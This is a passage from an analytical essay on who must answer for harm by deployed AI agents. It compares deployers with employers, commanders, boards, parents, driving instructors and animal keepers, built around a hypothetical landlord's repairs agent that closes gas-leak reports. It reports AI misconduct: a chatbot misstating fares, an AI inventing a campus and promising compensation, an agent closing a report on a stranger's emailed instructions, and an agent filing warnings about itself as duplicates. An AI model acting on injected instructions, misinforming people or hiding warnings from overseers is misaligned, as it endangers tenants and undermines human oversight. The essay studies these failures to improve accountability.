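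Champagne and Tonkens, who proposed the blank cheque for military robots, extend it to all robots in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (2023). Whoever activates a robot would publicly accept, before any harm occurs, blame and punishment for whatever it does. Anyone unwilling to accept them could leave the robot switched off. They argue that this would be a better deterrent than the alternatives.

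Kiener objects that blame requires fault, and that declaring oneself blameworthy does not create fault. Champagne and Tonkens answer that the person who vouched for the robot is connected to the harm, since the robot would never have acted if she had not vouched for it. But this shows only that she helped to cause the harm, and someone can cause harm without being to blame, as the lorry driver did. If the association's director signed such a declaration and then took every precaution, blaming her for the poisoning would be just as unfair as if she had signed nothing.

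Champagne and Tonkens compare their proposal with cases in which other people assign the responsibility, which they regard as close to mob violence. In their example, a mob blames a man for killings by a robot he neither built nor activated. That is plainly unjust, but a tenant who questions the landlord who ran the agent has standing to do so, and she shouldn't have to wait for someone to volunteer to take responsibility.

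A deployer can agree in advance to pay for harm it did not culpably cause. The association could promise to compensate any tenant injured by its agent's mistakes, and that promise would bind it even if no one were to blame. It could also name the person who will answer questions about the agent. That person should have the power to change how the agent runs, because an overseer without that power who had to accept the role as a condition of her job would be a scapegoat.

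### Moral entanglement

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) accepts that nobody may be to blame for harm from an autonomous system and explains the duty to respond through "moral entanglement". People are morally entangled with the behaviour of someone or something else when it is unclear where their own agency ends and the other's begins. For example, if a child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, the parents should apologise and help clean up, even though they did not pour it. The people who design and deploy an AI system are entangled with it because they determine how it responds and what kinds of input it receives.

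Goetze holds that strong entanglements create an obligation to take responsibility, while weak ones only give a reason to. An entanglement's strength depends on how important the connection is to a person's identity. This test is awkward for deployers because a landlord that regarded its software as a minor office purchase would owe its tenants less than one that prided itself on its technology. Goetze could reply that the relevant identity is the landlord's identity as a landlord. But then the obligation seems to come from the landlord's role, as it does for Kiener, and how the landlord sees itself adds little.

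Goetze better accounts for people whom strict answerability leaves out. A clerk in the association's rent office, who has had nothing to do with the repairs system, may feel that she should apologize when she next speaks to the poisoned tenant. She did not contribute to the poisoning and had no duty to prevent it, so the tenant can't demand anything of her. Her apology would still make sense, unlike a stranger's, because she works for the landlord that ran the agent.

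## Comparison with employers, military commanders and company boards

If a human clerk had closed the boiler reports, the tenant could have questioned both the clerk and the housing association. The clerk could have explained what she thought the messages meant, and the association could have disciplined her. An AI agent can also write an explanation, but it cannot lose a job or pay compensation.

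Employers, military commanders and company boards all supervise people who can answer for themselves, and legal rules establish when the supervisor is also liable. These rules concern liability, but they are useful evidence about answerability because they determine what a supervisor must show to avoid liability. The roles differ in what the supervisor must find out, what power to intervene the supervisor is assumed to have, what defence is available, and whether the supervised person is also answerable. The comparison with deployers also depends on what changes when an AI system replaces that person.

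### An employer's two liabilities

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of American law on people who act for others. Under it, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of her job. This is called vicarious liability, and it does not require any fault by the employer. If a clerk carelessly throws away a report of a gas leak, her employer is liable even if it chose and trained her well and checked her work that morning.

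Monitoring is therefore no defence to vicarious liability. The association could argue that the clerk was not careless, was not doing her job at the time, or was an independent contractor. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that courts decide whether someone is a contractor from the contract and how much control the other party exercised. The clerk remains liable too, though she probably has less money than her employer.

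An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement's rule, which covers harm caused by negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" the person acting for the employer. This liability depends on what the employer found out and did. It is based on the assumption that the employer can correct or dismiss the employee. The employer can defend itself by arguing that it took reasonable care or that the harm was not foreseeable.

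One event can create both liabilities. If the clerk lost two gas reports in March and the association left her in the same job until she lost a third in May, the association is liable for her carelessness in May and for its own carelessness in keeping her there. It has to give reasons for how it supervised her only when answering for its own carelessness.

### When the employee is software

Vicarious liability requires someone else to have committed a wrong, and software cannot commit a legal wrong because it has no legal duties. Under the Restatement of Agency, an agent must also be a person and consent to the role. Kolt therefore uses agency law as a model for new rules, without claiming that it already applies to AI.

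One way to adapt vicarious liability is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless. Kolt cites the view of the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a person. This comparison works well if the agent closes a message that says "I can smell gas". It works less well for mistakes that no clerk would make, such as closing a report because a stranger emailed instructions to do so.

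The employer's liability for its own carelessness transfers more easily to deployers, because people choose, configure and supervise AI systems. Many American courts hold an employer liable for negligent supervision only if the employee committed a wrong, but a person can be careless in supervising something that cannot commit one, as when a builder leaves a crane running unattended.

Gabison and Xian extend this liability to cases where an agent recruits other agents. They treat the deployer's choice of the first agent as a matter of selection, but consider that agent's choice of others more likely to be a matter of supervision. If the association's agent passed repairs to a heating contractor's agent, the association would have to explain how it supervised that choice.

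Supervising an AI agent also differs from supervising an employee. Kolt points out that bonuses and dismissal work on people who care about money or reputation, whereas an AI agent often fails because it lacks competence. People who act for others have a legal duty to tell the person they act for important facts. A clerk who is unsure about a message should say so, and her employer can rely on this to some extent. With an AI agent, it is hard to tell what it "knows" or whether it reports this accurately, so the deployer has to find out in other ways much of what an employee would have said.

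The deployer also has some advantages over an employer. Software can record everything it does, and people can run experiments on it that they could not run on an employee. Kolt also discusses using other AI agents as monitors. A second system could read all 400 of the association's daily closures, but it might miss the same errors as the first, and staff might trust it and check less themselves.

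Two features of agency law could let deployers escape liability too easily. First, it requires that harm be foreseeable, and Kolt doubts that this requirement suits highly unpredictable agents. The requirement matters little for the boiler reports, since some wrong closures were almost certain, but it could matter for a kind of failure that nobody had seen before. Second, it ties liability to control, and Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs.

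Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. By that standard, the software company should answer for defects that only it could find, and the association should answer for letting the agent close gas reports at all.

Hilbert thinks agency law works well for deployers but may not apply to the companies that train the models. An American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, suggests that it can apply to at least some suppliers. A rejected job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal court let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. Because the alleged agent was a company, the court did not have to treat software as a legal person.

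### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which said that passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt flew and applied in time but did not get the refund, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

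Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been weak even for advice from an employee, since employers are generally liable for what their staff carelessly tell customers.

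The tribunal, however, treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website rather than as an employee, and held that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. On this approach, the chatbot's statement is the company's own, so there is no second party whose wrong has to be attributed to the company.

The tribunal still had to find that Air Canada had been careless, but it gave little reasoning on this point. It explained why a customer need not check one part of a website against another, but not what testing would have been enough. Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. The decision does not bind other courts, and a company with good test records might persuade one to decide differently.

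A Munich court went further on 28 May 2026, when it granted an interim injunction and held Google directly liable after an AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results, falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users should check them, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google says its summaries "reflect" information already on the web. German law does not require fault for an order to stop making a false statement, so such a ruling does little to establish how carefully a company must monitor its system.

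A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. Sixth Tone reports that a user surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, it said it would pay compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there and lost. The court held that the AI could not make a binding promise on its own and that the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. According to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, neither side appealed, and Chinese courts now ask whether the company was at fault.

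Air Canada's chatbot made a statement about the airline's own fares, while Liang had asked about somebody else's university. If the association's agent tells a tenant that an engineer will come on Thursday, the statement is much closer to the one in the Air Canada case. But if the agent closes a report without telling the tenant anything, it has made no statement, so the tenant would have to base a claim on the association's carelessness in supervising the agent.

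### What a commander has to find out

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes military commanders responsible for some crimes that they neither ordered nor committed. The forces must be under the commander's effective control, and the crimes must result from a failure to control them properly. Article 28 then sets two further conditions, which *Prosecutor v. Bemba* quotes:

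- The commander knew or, in the circumstances, should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes.
- The commander did not do everything "necessary and reasonable" that he or she could have done to prevent the crimes, to stop or punish them, or to hand them over to the authorities for investigation.

A soldier who commits murder remains guilty of it, so the commander's responsibility is additional. The commander's defence is that he could not have been expected to know, or that he did what he reasonably could.

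In 2009, ICC judges interpreted "should have known" as requiring commanders to make an active effort to learn what their troops were doing. A commander who arranges never to receive reports would fail that test. An older treaty, Additional Protocol I of 1977, instead covers superiors who already had information that should have enabled them to recognise the danger. ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* classes both wordings as constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats someone as knowing what she should have known.

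The standard for civilian superiors is less demanding than the one for military commanders. Article 28, as set out in University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, requires that they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A landlord is a civilian body, but it is still reasonable to expect it, as a deployer, to look for trouble as a commander must. Both standards concern criminal punishment, and some scholars think that even commanders should not be guilty of other people's deliberate crimes because of mere negligence. That objection is much weaker when the only consequence is having to explain oneself.

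### The Bemba appeal

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese armed movement that sent troops to the neighbouring Central African Republic in October 2002. Over four and a half months, some of them murdered, raped and pillaged. The ICC convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He had set up inquiries into the allegations, but the trial judges found his measures inadequate.

The appeal judgment, ICC (2018), lists other measures the trial judges thought the commander could have taken. He could have trained and supervised the troops properly, conducted genuine investigations, given clearer orders, moved troops away from civilians, dismissed offenders, and shared information with the authorities. Most of these have counterparts for a deployer, which can test an agent, investigate its mistakes, rewrite its instructions, stop assigning it gas reports, replace it, and tell the provider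 what went wrong.

The appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two on 8 June 2018. Part of the reason was procedural. According to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), the majority held that many of the crimes fell outside the charges, which left one murder, the rapes of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. It also found seven errors in how the trial judges had assessed his measures. Five of them are relevant to deployers:

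- They did not properly consider the limits on a remote commander with troops in a foreign country, where he depended on local authorities.
- They blamed him for the poor execution or limited results of inquiries he had ordered.
- They treated his wish to protect his troops' reputation as showing that his measures were not in good faith.
- They judged the measures against all the alleged crimes, not the much smaller number proved.
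- They held that he should have moved troops away from civilians, although the charges had not identified this as something he should have done.

The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. They said that reports of the crimes had consistently reached Bemba, that the crimes had continued throughout, and that he could not point to any investigation he had attempted and found impossible. They also thought the majority had given too little weight to the trial judges' findings of fact. An expert in ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the words "all" and "necessary" imply high expectations, but that the majority "placed the bar quite low". Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* also finds the appeal judgment's treatment of remote commanders inadequate.

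The dissenters' reasoning about distance is more convincing when applied to deployers. Suppose the software company holds the records of closed reports. Like Bemba, the association could say that it depended on someone else to investigate. The dissenters would ask whether it had requested the records and been refused, because an association that never asked does not know that it could not get them.

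The majority is more persuasive about hindsight. Bemba complained that the trial judges had compared his conduct with "a list of hypothetical measures", and it is easy to write such a list for a landlord after a poisoning. It is fairer to name a particular measure and ask why the landlord did not take it with the staff and information it had at the time.

The point about poor execution applies less well to the association. *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018) reproduces the majority's reason, that a commander must leave an independent inquiry free to do its work. The association's overseer is not conducting one, and the association must make sure she reads the reports.

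### Weapons that commit no crime

Command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, so it faces the same difficulty as vicarious liability. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, the weapon has committed no crime. Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that command responsibility therefore could not cover such weapons. It also noted that a commander cannot punish a machine, although punishment is one way commanders are supposed to respond to soldiers' crimes.

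Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that a commander who decides to launch an autonomous weapon is accountable for that decision, as with any other weapon. If she sends it into a crowded town knowing that it can't tell soldiers from civilians, she may herself commit a war crime, and holding her responsible doesn't require treating the weapon as her subordinate. If an officer below her launched it criminally, she may also be responsible for failing to stop that officer. These answers don't cover a commander who was merely careless about a weapon that then did something nobody intended.

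A court could fill this gap by treating the weapon as a subordinate, but criminal courts are rightly wary of convicting people by analogy. A separate offence of failing to supervise a weapon properly would be clearer. The commander would be liable for their own omission, so it would not matter whether the machine could commit a crime. This also seems the right model for answerability outside criminal law. The tenant can ask the association what it failed to do without first showing that the agent did wrong.

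### Boards and the reports they receive

Company directors supervise less closely, since they usually meet only a few times a year and executives run the business. The best-known rules on their duty to monitor come from Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court said that directors did not have to install a system to look for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect.

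The 1996 *Caremark* decision moved away from that view. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after allegations that its employees had paid doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for not preventing this. The judge approved a settlement that required little of the directors, but said that a board must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for reporting information to the board, even if nothing has yet looked suspicious.

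Since 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court has recognised two ways directors can breach their duty of oversight. They can utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to oversee it, for example by ignoring warnings. Shareholders must show bad faith in either case, so directors can defend themselves by showing that they made an honest attempt, even a poor one.

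*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that directors' duty to monitor still has some force. In 2015, ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to a shareholder's complaint, managers had known of contamination problems for years, but the board had no food-safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors replied that the company followed food-safety regulations and that managers briefed them on operations. The court held that this was not a board-level system for monitoring the most important risk to an ice-cream maker, and let the case proceed without deciding whether the directors were liable.

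The law assumes that directors can demand reports and replace executives. Executives also have oversight duties within their own areas, as a Delaware court confirmed in 2023. But directors and executives owe these duties to the company, and shareholders enforce them on its behalf. Even if the association were a Delaware company, the poisoned tenant could not sue its directors for breaching them.

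Replacing a clerk with an AI agent changes the board's duty less than the employer's, because the directors still supervise human executives. Gas safety is as important to a landlord as food safety is to an ice-cream maker such as Blue Bell. A landlord's board that heard only that average repair times were improving would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's board. The board's duty changes more if the agent also writes the reports that directors read. The directors then need another source of information, such as what engineers find when they visit the flats.

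Another Delaware decision suggests a limit. After hackers put malicious code into SolarWinds' software updates, shareholders claimed that its directors had failed to oversee cybersecurity. A judge dismissed the claim in 2022 because the shareholders had not adequately alleged bad faith, and doubted that the duty of oversight covered a business risk when the company itself had not broken the law. Courts might treat poor monitoring of an AI agent similarly. But as laws such as Colorado's take effect, more AI failures will also be breaches of law, and directors will find it harder to call them ordinary business risks.

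### Before anything has looked wrong

A careful employer, a commander and a board must all respond to a clear warning. The rules differ more before a warning arrives. The table applies them to four versions of the housing case, as if the commander's test covered harmful closures as well as crimes.

| Version of the case | Employer, for a clerk who closed the same report | Employer, for its own supervision | Commander | Board |
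|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see closed reports, and nobody has complained | Liable if she was careless | Liable | Probably liable | Liable if the directors never tried to set up any reporting on gas safety |
| The overseer reads a random 2% and has found nothing | Liable if she was careless | Possibly liable | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| An engineer reports a wrongly closed gas report, and a manager ignores it | Liable if she was careless | Liable | Liable if the report reached or should have reached the commander | Liable only if the directors consciously ignored the warning or never set up reporting |
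| The agent cannot close gas reports, checks are careful, and it misreads "It's happened again" | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

The choice of role matters a lot in the second version. A board could be satisfied with a working system and a monthly report of no problems in the sample. An employer would have to show that reading 2% was reasonable, which is difficult when an average of 62.5 harmful closures would occur by the time the overseer recognised one. The employer's standard suits a deployer better because the association sets the agent's daily work, whereas directors mostly rely on executives who have duties of their own.

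Even an employer's usual level of checking may be too low for an AI agent. An employer can reasonably check an experienced clerk's work only occasionally, partly because the clerk can ring a tenant who sounds ill, tell her manager that a rule is dangerous, or refuse to follow it. The clerk also handles only some of the reports, so her colleagues may understand a phrase that she misunderstands, whereas a single agent handles every report and may misunderstand the phrase every time. The association should therefore check an agent more closely than it would check a clerk with a good record, even before any tenant has complained.

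The association could relax this if tests showed that the agent reliably passed doubtful messages to a person, which is part of what it expects of a clerk. But the tests would have to include messages as vague as those tenants actually write. A lack of complaints would be much weaker evidence, because a tenant may not know that the agent has closed her report.

In the fourth version, none of these rules would make the association liable, though the tenant could still ask it for an explanation. Its lawyers might advise silence, but the association has a good answer and would gain little by withholding it.

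## Comparison with parents, driving instructors and keepers of animals

Parents, driving instructors and keepers of animals supervise those who cannot answer for themselves, or cannot yet do so fully, whereas employers, commanders and company boards supervise people who can. Duff says that very young children may not yet be able to take part in the practices through which people hold one another responsible. A dog will never be able to take part in them. A learner driver can answer for most of what she does, but she is still acquiring the skill that driving requires.

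The duties of parents, driving instructors and keepers of animals do not depend on a wrong by the child, learner or animal. According to a Canadian judgment quoted in *Negligence and the Parental Duty to Supervise Children* (2014), the parent's duty applies "irrespective of the wrongdoing or the liability of a child". These roles therefore resemble the deployer's more closely in this respect than those of employers and commanders, whose vicarious liability and command responsibility require a subordinate's wrong, which software cannot commit.

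### The truant's parent

In England and Wales, a parent commits an offence under section 444 of the *Education Act 1996* if a child registered at a school fails to attend regularly. Duff points out that the parent cannot defend herself by saying that going to school was the child's responsibility, or that she told him to go and punished him when he didn't.

Parents can also be convicted if they did not know that their child was missing school. In *Isle of Wight Council v Platt* (2017), the UK Supreme Court described a 1969 case in which magistrates had acquitted parents who did not know about their daughter's absence and acted as soon as they found out. A higher court told the magistrates to convict. The law excuses absence through sickness or another "unavoidable cause", but courts interpret that phrase narrowly, and it did not cover a 15-year-old who left home to live with her boyfriend.

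A parent who *knows* about the truancy and fails to stop it commits a more serious offence, which can lead to three months in prison, but she has a defence if she proves that she had a reasonable justification. The lesser offence, which carries only a fine, has no such defence. It imposes strict liability rather than strict answerability because the parent's good reasons cannot clear her.

Alison Barnfather, a mother convicted under this law, challenged it in 2003. Her lawyers argued that it branded "utterly blameless" parents as criminals, according to Community Care. Two judges upheld her conviction, although one of them, Mr Justice Elias, would have ruled the law disproportionate. He thought a conviction suggests that a parent is indifferent or incompetent, which is unfair to a parent who did nothing wrong. This is a good objection to convicting blameless parents, but a much weaker one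 to asking parents what they did to get their child to school.

The truancy rule is also workable because it concerns a definite result. In the Isle of Wight case, a father took his daughter on holiday for seven school days without permission, though her attendance was still above 90%. The Supreme Court held that "regularly" means in accordance with the school's rules, partly because a looser meaning would leave parents unsure what was criminal. A law against "dangerous closures" would leave landlords equally unsure. A strict rule requiring a person to read every gas report within four hours would suit them better, because anyone could check compliance.

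### Whether a test record can play the part of age

Hong Kong's legal information service, CLIC, says in *Parents as defendants* that parents are not automatically liable for harm their children do, and courts in England and Australia take the same view. Parents are liable if they supervise carelessly. Truancy is an exception to the rule against automatic liability.

In *Smith v Leurs* (1945), the High Court of Australia considered a 13-year-old who had hit another boy in the eye with a stone from a catapult. His parents knew he had the catapult, had warned him of the danger and told him to use it only at home. The court held that they had done enough. Chief Justice Latham said that a two-year-old playing with another baby should not have a knife or a box of matches, but this boy was old enough to understand a warning, and there was no sign that he would disobey or wanted to hurt anyone.

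A parent's liability depends on what the child is doing as well as the child's age. Law Handbook SA, a guide to South Australian law, describes a case in which a father was not liable for giving a 12-year-old a dart, and says the result would have been different with a gun. In a 2008 case about a bouncy castle, an English court held that parents need not keep children under constant surveillance, though some activities may require it (New Law Journal's *Harris v Perry*).

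A deployer can infer less from an agent's good test record than a parent can from a child's age. A 16-year-old is more sensible than a six-year-old about matches, traffic and strangers, including in situations that nobody has rehearsed. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) recommends that developers publish track records as grounds for trust, but adds that an AI system is trustworthy only for particular tasks and users. If an agent has correctly sorted 10,000 messages about dripping taps, that is very little evidence that it will correctly sort messages about gas.

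Even a relevant record may be weaker evidence than it seems, as in Utah's acne pilot. If the housing association's agent handles 300 realistic test messages about gas without a dangerous closure, its error rate could still be 1%.

Children also rarely become less mature overnight, whereas a new version of a system can be worse than the old one. Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8% for resisting emotional grooming and manipulation, GPT-5.2 scored 90% and GPT-5.4 scored 77%. The benchmark is unrelated to boilers, but it shows why a record should count only for the version that produced it. The deployer has one advantage over a parent, because it can rerun the same 300 tests after every update.

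A test record can justify less monitoring of a particular version of an agent at a particular task, just as a child's age can justify less supervision. But growing up also transfers responsibility to the child. According to the Canadian judgment, the parent's duty diminishes as people increasingly expect the child to behave like an adult, and the boy with the catapult had to pay £305 in damages himself. An agent does not take on any of the association's responsibility when the association watches it less closely.

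### Instructors and the second brake

A driving instructor can often take over from the learner, sometimes with a separate brake. The Supreme Court of Maryland's *Greenway v. Craft* (1970) shows why an instructor who brakes promptly may still not have done her job.

Lynda Craft was 16 and had received about three hours of driving lessons. Her instructor told her to turn into a petrol station, where she turned wide and headed towards a parked car. When she was a car length or two from a man cleaning its windscreen, she hit the accelerator by mistake. According to Craft, the instructor stepped on his brake "right away", but it broke. Her car pinned the man against the parked car and fractured his leg.

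The trial judge had ruled for the defendants without letting the jury decide. The higher court ordered a new trial. It thought the instructor's braking had probably almost stopped the car, so he may have intervened about as well as anyone could have in the last second. But a jury could still find him negligent for letting a beginner drive into a petrol station and make such an erratic turn. The court added that a defendant who blames faulty brakes must show that somebody had properly inspected them, and it found no evidence that anyone had.

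An older case, *Greenie v. Nashua Buick Co* (1932), illustrates the same point about time. A car dealer's employee was teaching a 74-year-old customer to use an unfamiliar kind of gear change. After some "theoretical" instruction, the customer drove slowly out onto a busy road. Both men noticed another car too late. The instructor pulled the emergency brake, but the customer apparently pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, and the cars collided. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire accepted that the instructor could be negligent even though the jury had cleared the learner. He might have been wrong to let the customer drive there at all, or might have failed to notice the other car early enough.

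Courts therefore judge a late intervention partly by what the instructor could have done earlier. If the overseer suspends the agent within a minute of reading the message about the boiler, that counts in her favour. But the association still has to explain why it let the agent close gas reports after, say, three hours of testing.

A supervisor with a second set of controls also has a duty to use them when there is time, and a reason to check that they work. It also matters which control the supervisor uses. In *Cullinan v. Kooharian*, a Rhode Island case, an unlicensed driver refused to give up the wheel. The court said that a supervising driver could not escape liability simply by withdrawing permission, and would have breached his duty if he had had time to stop the driver and had not tried. Adding "do not close gas reports" to an AI agent's instructions is rather like withdrawing permission,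 while removing its access to the function that closes reports is more like switching off the ignition.

The comparison with driving instructors is in some ways too generous to deployers and too harsh on overseers. An instructor sees the road at the same time as the learner, so she can brake in time to prevent a collision. An overseer who reads closures the next morning can press the stop button only after the mistake has happened. The association could give her something closer to the instructor's brake by delaying each closure until she has had time to read it.

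On the other hand, learners make frequent mistakes during fairly short lessons, which helps instructors stay alert. An agent may go weeks without a serious mistake, so overseeing it can be more like the long, uneventful drives of Uber's safety drivers. In that case, it would be unfair to expect an overseer to react like an instructor.

A driver's inexperience does not reduce the victim's claim. In the English case *Nettleship v Weston*, the court held a learner to the standard of a competent driver, but it halved her injured instructor's damages because he was partly at fault. A deployer likewise cannot expect tenants to accept more danger while it is trying out its agent.

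### Tigers, dogs and known tendencies

The law on animals separates dangers that everybody should expect from those that a particular keeper knows about. The Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales, defines a dangerous species as one that is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and whose adults are likely either to cause severe damage unless restrained or to do severe damage if they do any. If a tiger mauls a visitor, its keeper is liable however strong the cage was and however gentle the tiger had always been. There are exceptions, such as harm that is wholly the victim's own fault.

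For other animals, such as dogs and horses, liability without fault requires more:

- The animal was likely to cause that kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
- The danger came from characteristics that are unusual in the species, or that are usual only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper knew about those characteristics. If an employee in charge of the animal knew, that is enough.

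The second condition can cover behaviour that is normal for an animal in particular circumstances. In 2003 the House of Lords held, by three to two, that the keepers of horses that had panicked and bolted onto a road were liable to an injured driver, even though bolting is normal for frightened horses. In the United States, the Restatement (Third) of Torts similarly distinguishes wild animals from others, but its rule on abnormally dangerous animals also covers owners who did not know of the dangerous tendency but had reason to.

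An agent does not fit neatly into the category of either dangerous or tame animals, because its danger depends on what it is allowed to do. The same software poses fairly little danger when it can only book engineers, and much more when it can close gas reports. A law that treated some agents like dangerous animals should therefore classify them by their powers and uses, not by model name.

The idea of a known tendency is more useful, but it has to be adapted for software. Suppose 1,000 landlords use the same agent, and each would see a certain dangerous failure once in five years on average. A landlord might use the agent for years and never see the failure. Across all the landlords, it would happen about 200 times a year, or nearly four times a week, so the software company could discover the tendency within days if the landlords reported it.

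The American standard is better here, because if only actual knowledge counted, a landlord would have a reason not to read the company's warnings. A deployer should count as knowing of a tendency once its own staff have seen it, the provider has warned of it, or reports that the deployer could reasonably be expected to follow have described it in the same version doing similar work. The condition about unusual characteristics should be dropped, because a fault such as misreading vague messages is more dangerous when every copy of an agent has it, even though it is then normal for the "species".

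When a provider changes a system, the system's good record should lapse, because the earlier version built up that record. A known dangerous tendency, however, should continue to count until tests show that the update has removed it, since the deployer already knows what to look for. Otherwise a provider could make a known fault stop counting just by issuing a new version number.

### Hilbert's village

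Hilbert uses all of these roles to explain who is responsible for an AI system, with the slogan "it takes a village to raise an AI". Those who choose what the system optimises are like parents choosing a child's language and values, and training is like upbringing and schooling. Deployment is like the rules of a school or club, and a user's prompt is like a directive from a teacher, coach or friend. If the system then shows signs of failure, somebody must correct it decisively.

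One person can be responsible at several stages. A parent who lends a car to a 15-year-old for driving lessons might be liable as the car's owner, for teaching badly, for entrusting the car to the child, or for supervising carelessly. Hilbert also cites an American case about online bullying as establishing that parents must continue to supervise once they know of a child's harmful conduct, and compares this to a company's duty to respond to harm after deployment. Wild animals are the extreme case, because whoever chose to keep one is strictly liable. Hilbert assigns this strict liability to deployment, use and later oversight, not to design or training.

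The village comparison helps with the housing case because it gives the association a distinct job. The association admitted the agent to its "school" and set the rules there, although it did not bring the agent up. The learner driver comparison is less helpful for dividing responsibility, since one parent does everything that the software company and the association do separately.

The comparison with a wild animal is the least convincing because it would place all the responsibility on the association and none on the software company. That might be fair if the company had handed over a finished product with a clear warning, but not if it trained the agent and can still change it.

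### Where the comparisons fail

Parents are raising somebody who will one day be responsible, which partly explains why the law lets children take risks. In the catapult case, one of the judges, Dixon, weighed the danger to others against the drawbacks of restricting boys to perfectly safe amusements. Restricting an agent does not spoil a childhood, so the association can permanently forbid it to close gas reports, and tenants have no reason to accept extra danger so that it can learn from its mistakes. A parent's duty to match supervision to the task and to the child's past conduct still applies to deployers, but much of the law's tolerance of risk does not.

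Animals do not follow complex instructions, so their keepers rely on fences and leads. A deployer can restrain its agent and also tell it what to avoid, and others can therefore ask more of the deployer. But instructions can fail, so it is still good practice to restrain the agent, as keepers restrain an animal whatever its mood.

The most serious difference is that a company can copy an AI agent a thousand times, or alter its character overnight from another city, and nobody can do either to a child or dog. Clatterbuck and colleagues draw on work by the philosopher Sven Nyholm. In one of Nyholm's examples, an adult supervises a child who robs a bank, and bears most or all of the responsibility because of that supervisory role. Nyholm applies the idea to a 2016 crash involving a Google self-driving car. Google's staff monitored and updated the car, so Google was at least partly responsible,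 assuming nobody had asked the passenger to supervise it. A software company that monitors and updates a landlord's AI agent likewise keeps part of the supervisor's role, whatever title the landlord has in the contract.

Suppose the association's agent passes all 300 gas tests in May, and the association lets it close gas reports. One night in June the company replaces the underlying model, and the next day the agent closes a message that says "boiler's making that noise again". The association cannot rely on the tests from May. If it could have postponed the update to repeat them, it has to explain why it didn't. If the company changed the model without telling anyone, it has more to explain, but the association must still explain why it agreed to a contract that allowed this.

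Suppose another landlord had reported the same fault to the company a week earlier. The company would then have known of the tendency and should have warned its other customers or withdrawn the update. Suppose also that it sent a warning to the association's repairs inbox, and the agent closed it as a duplicate. The association could truthfully say that none of its staff had seen the warning, but it would have to explain why it let the agent decide which warnings about itself staff would read.
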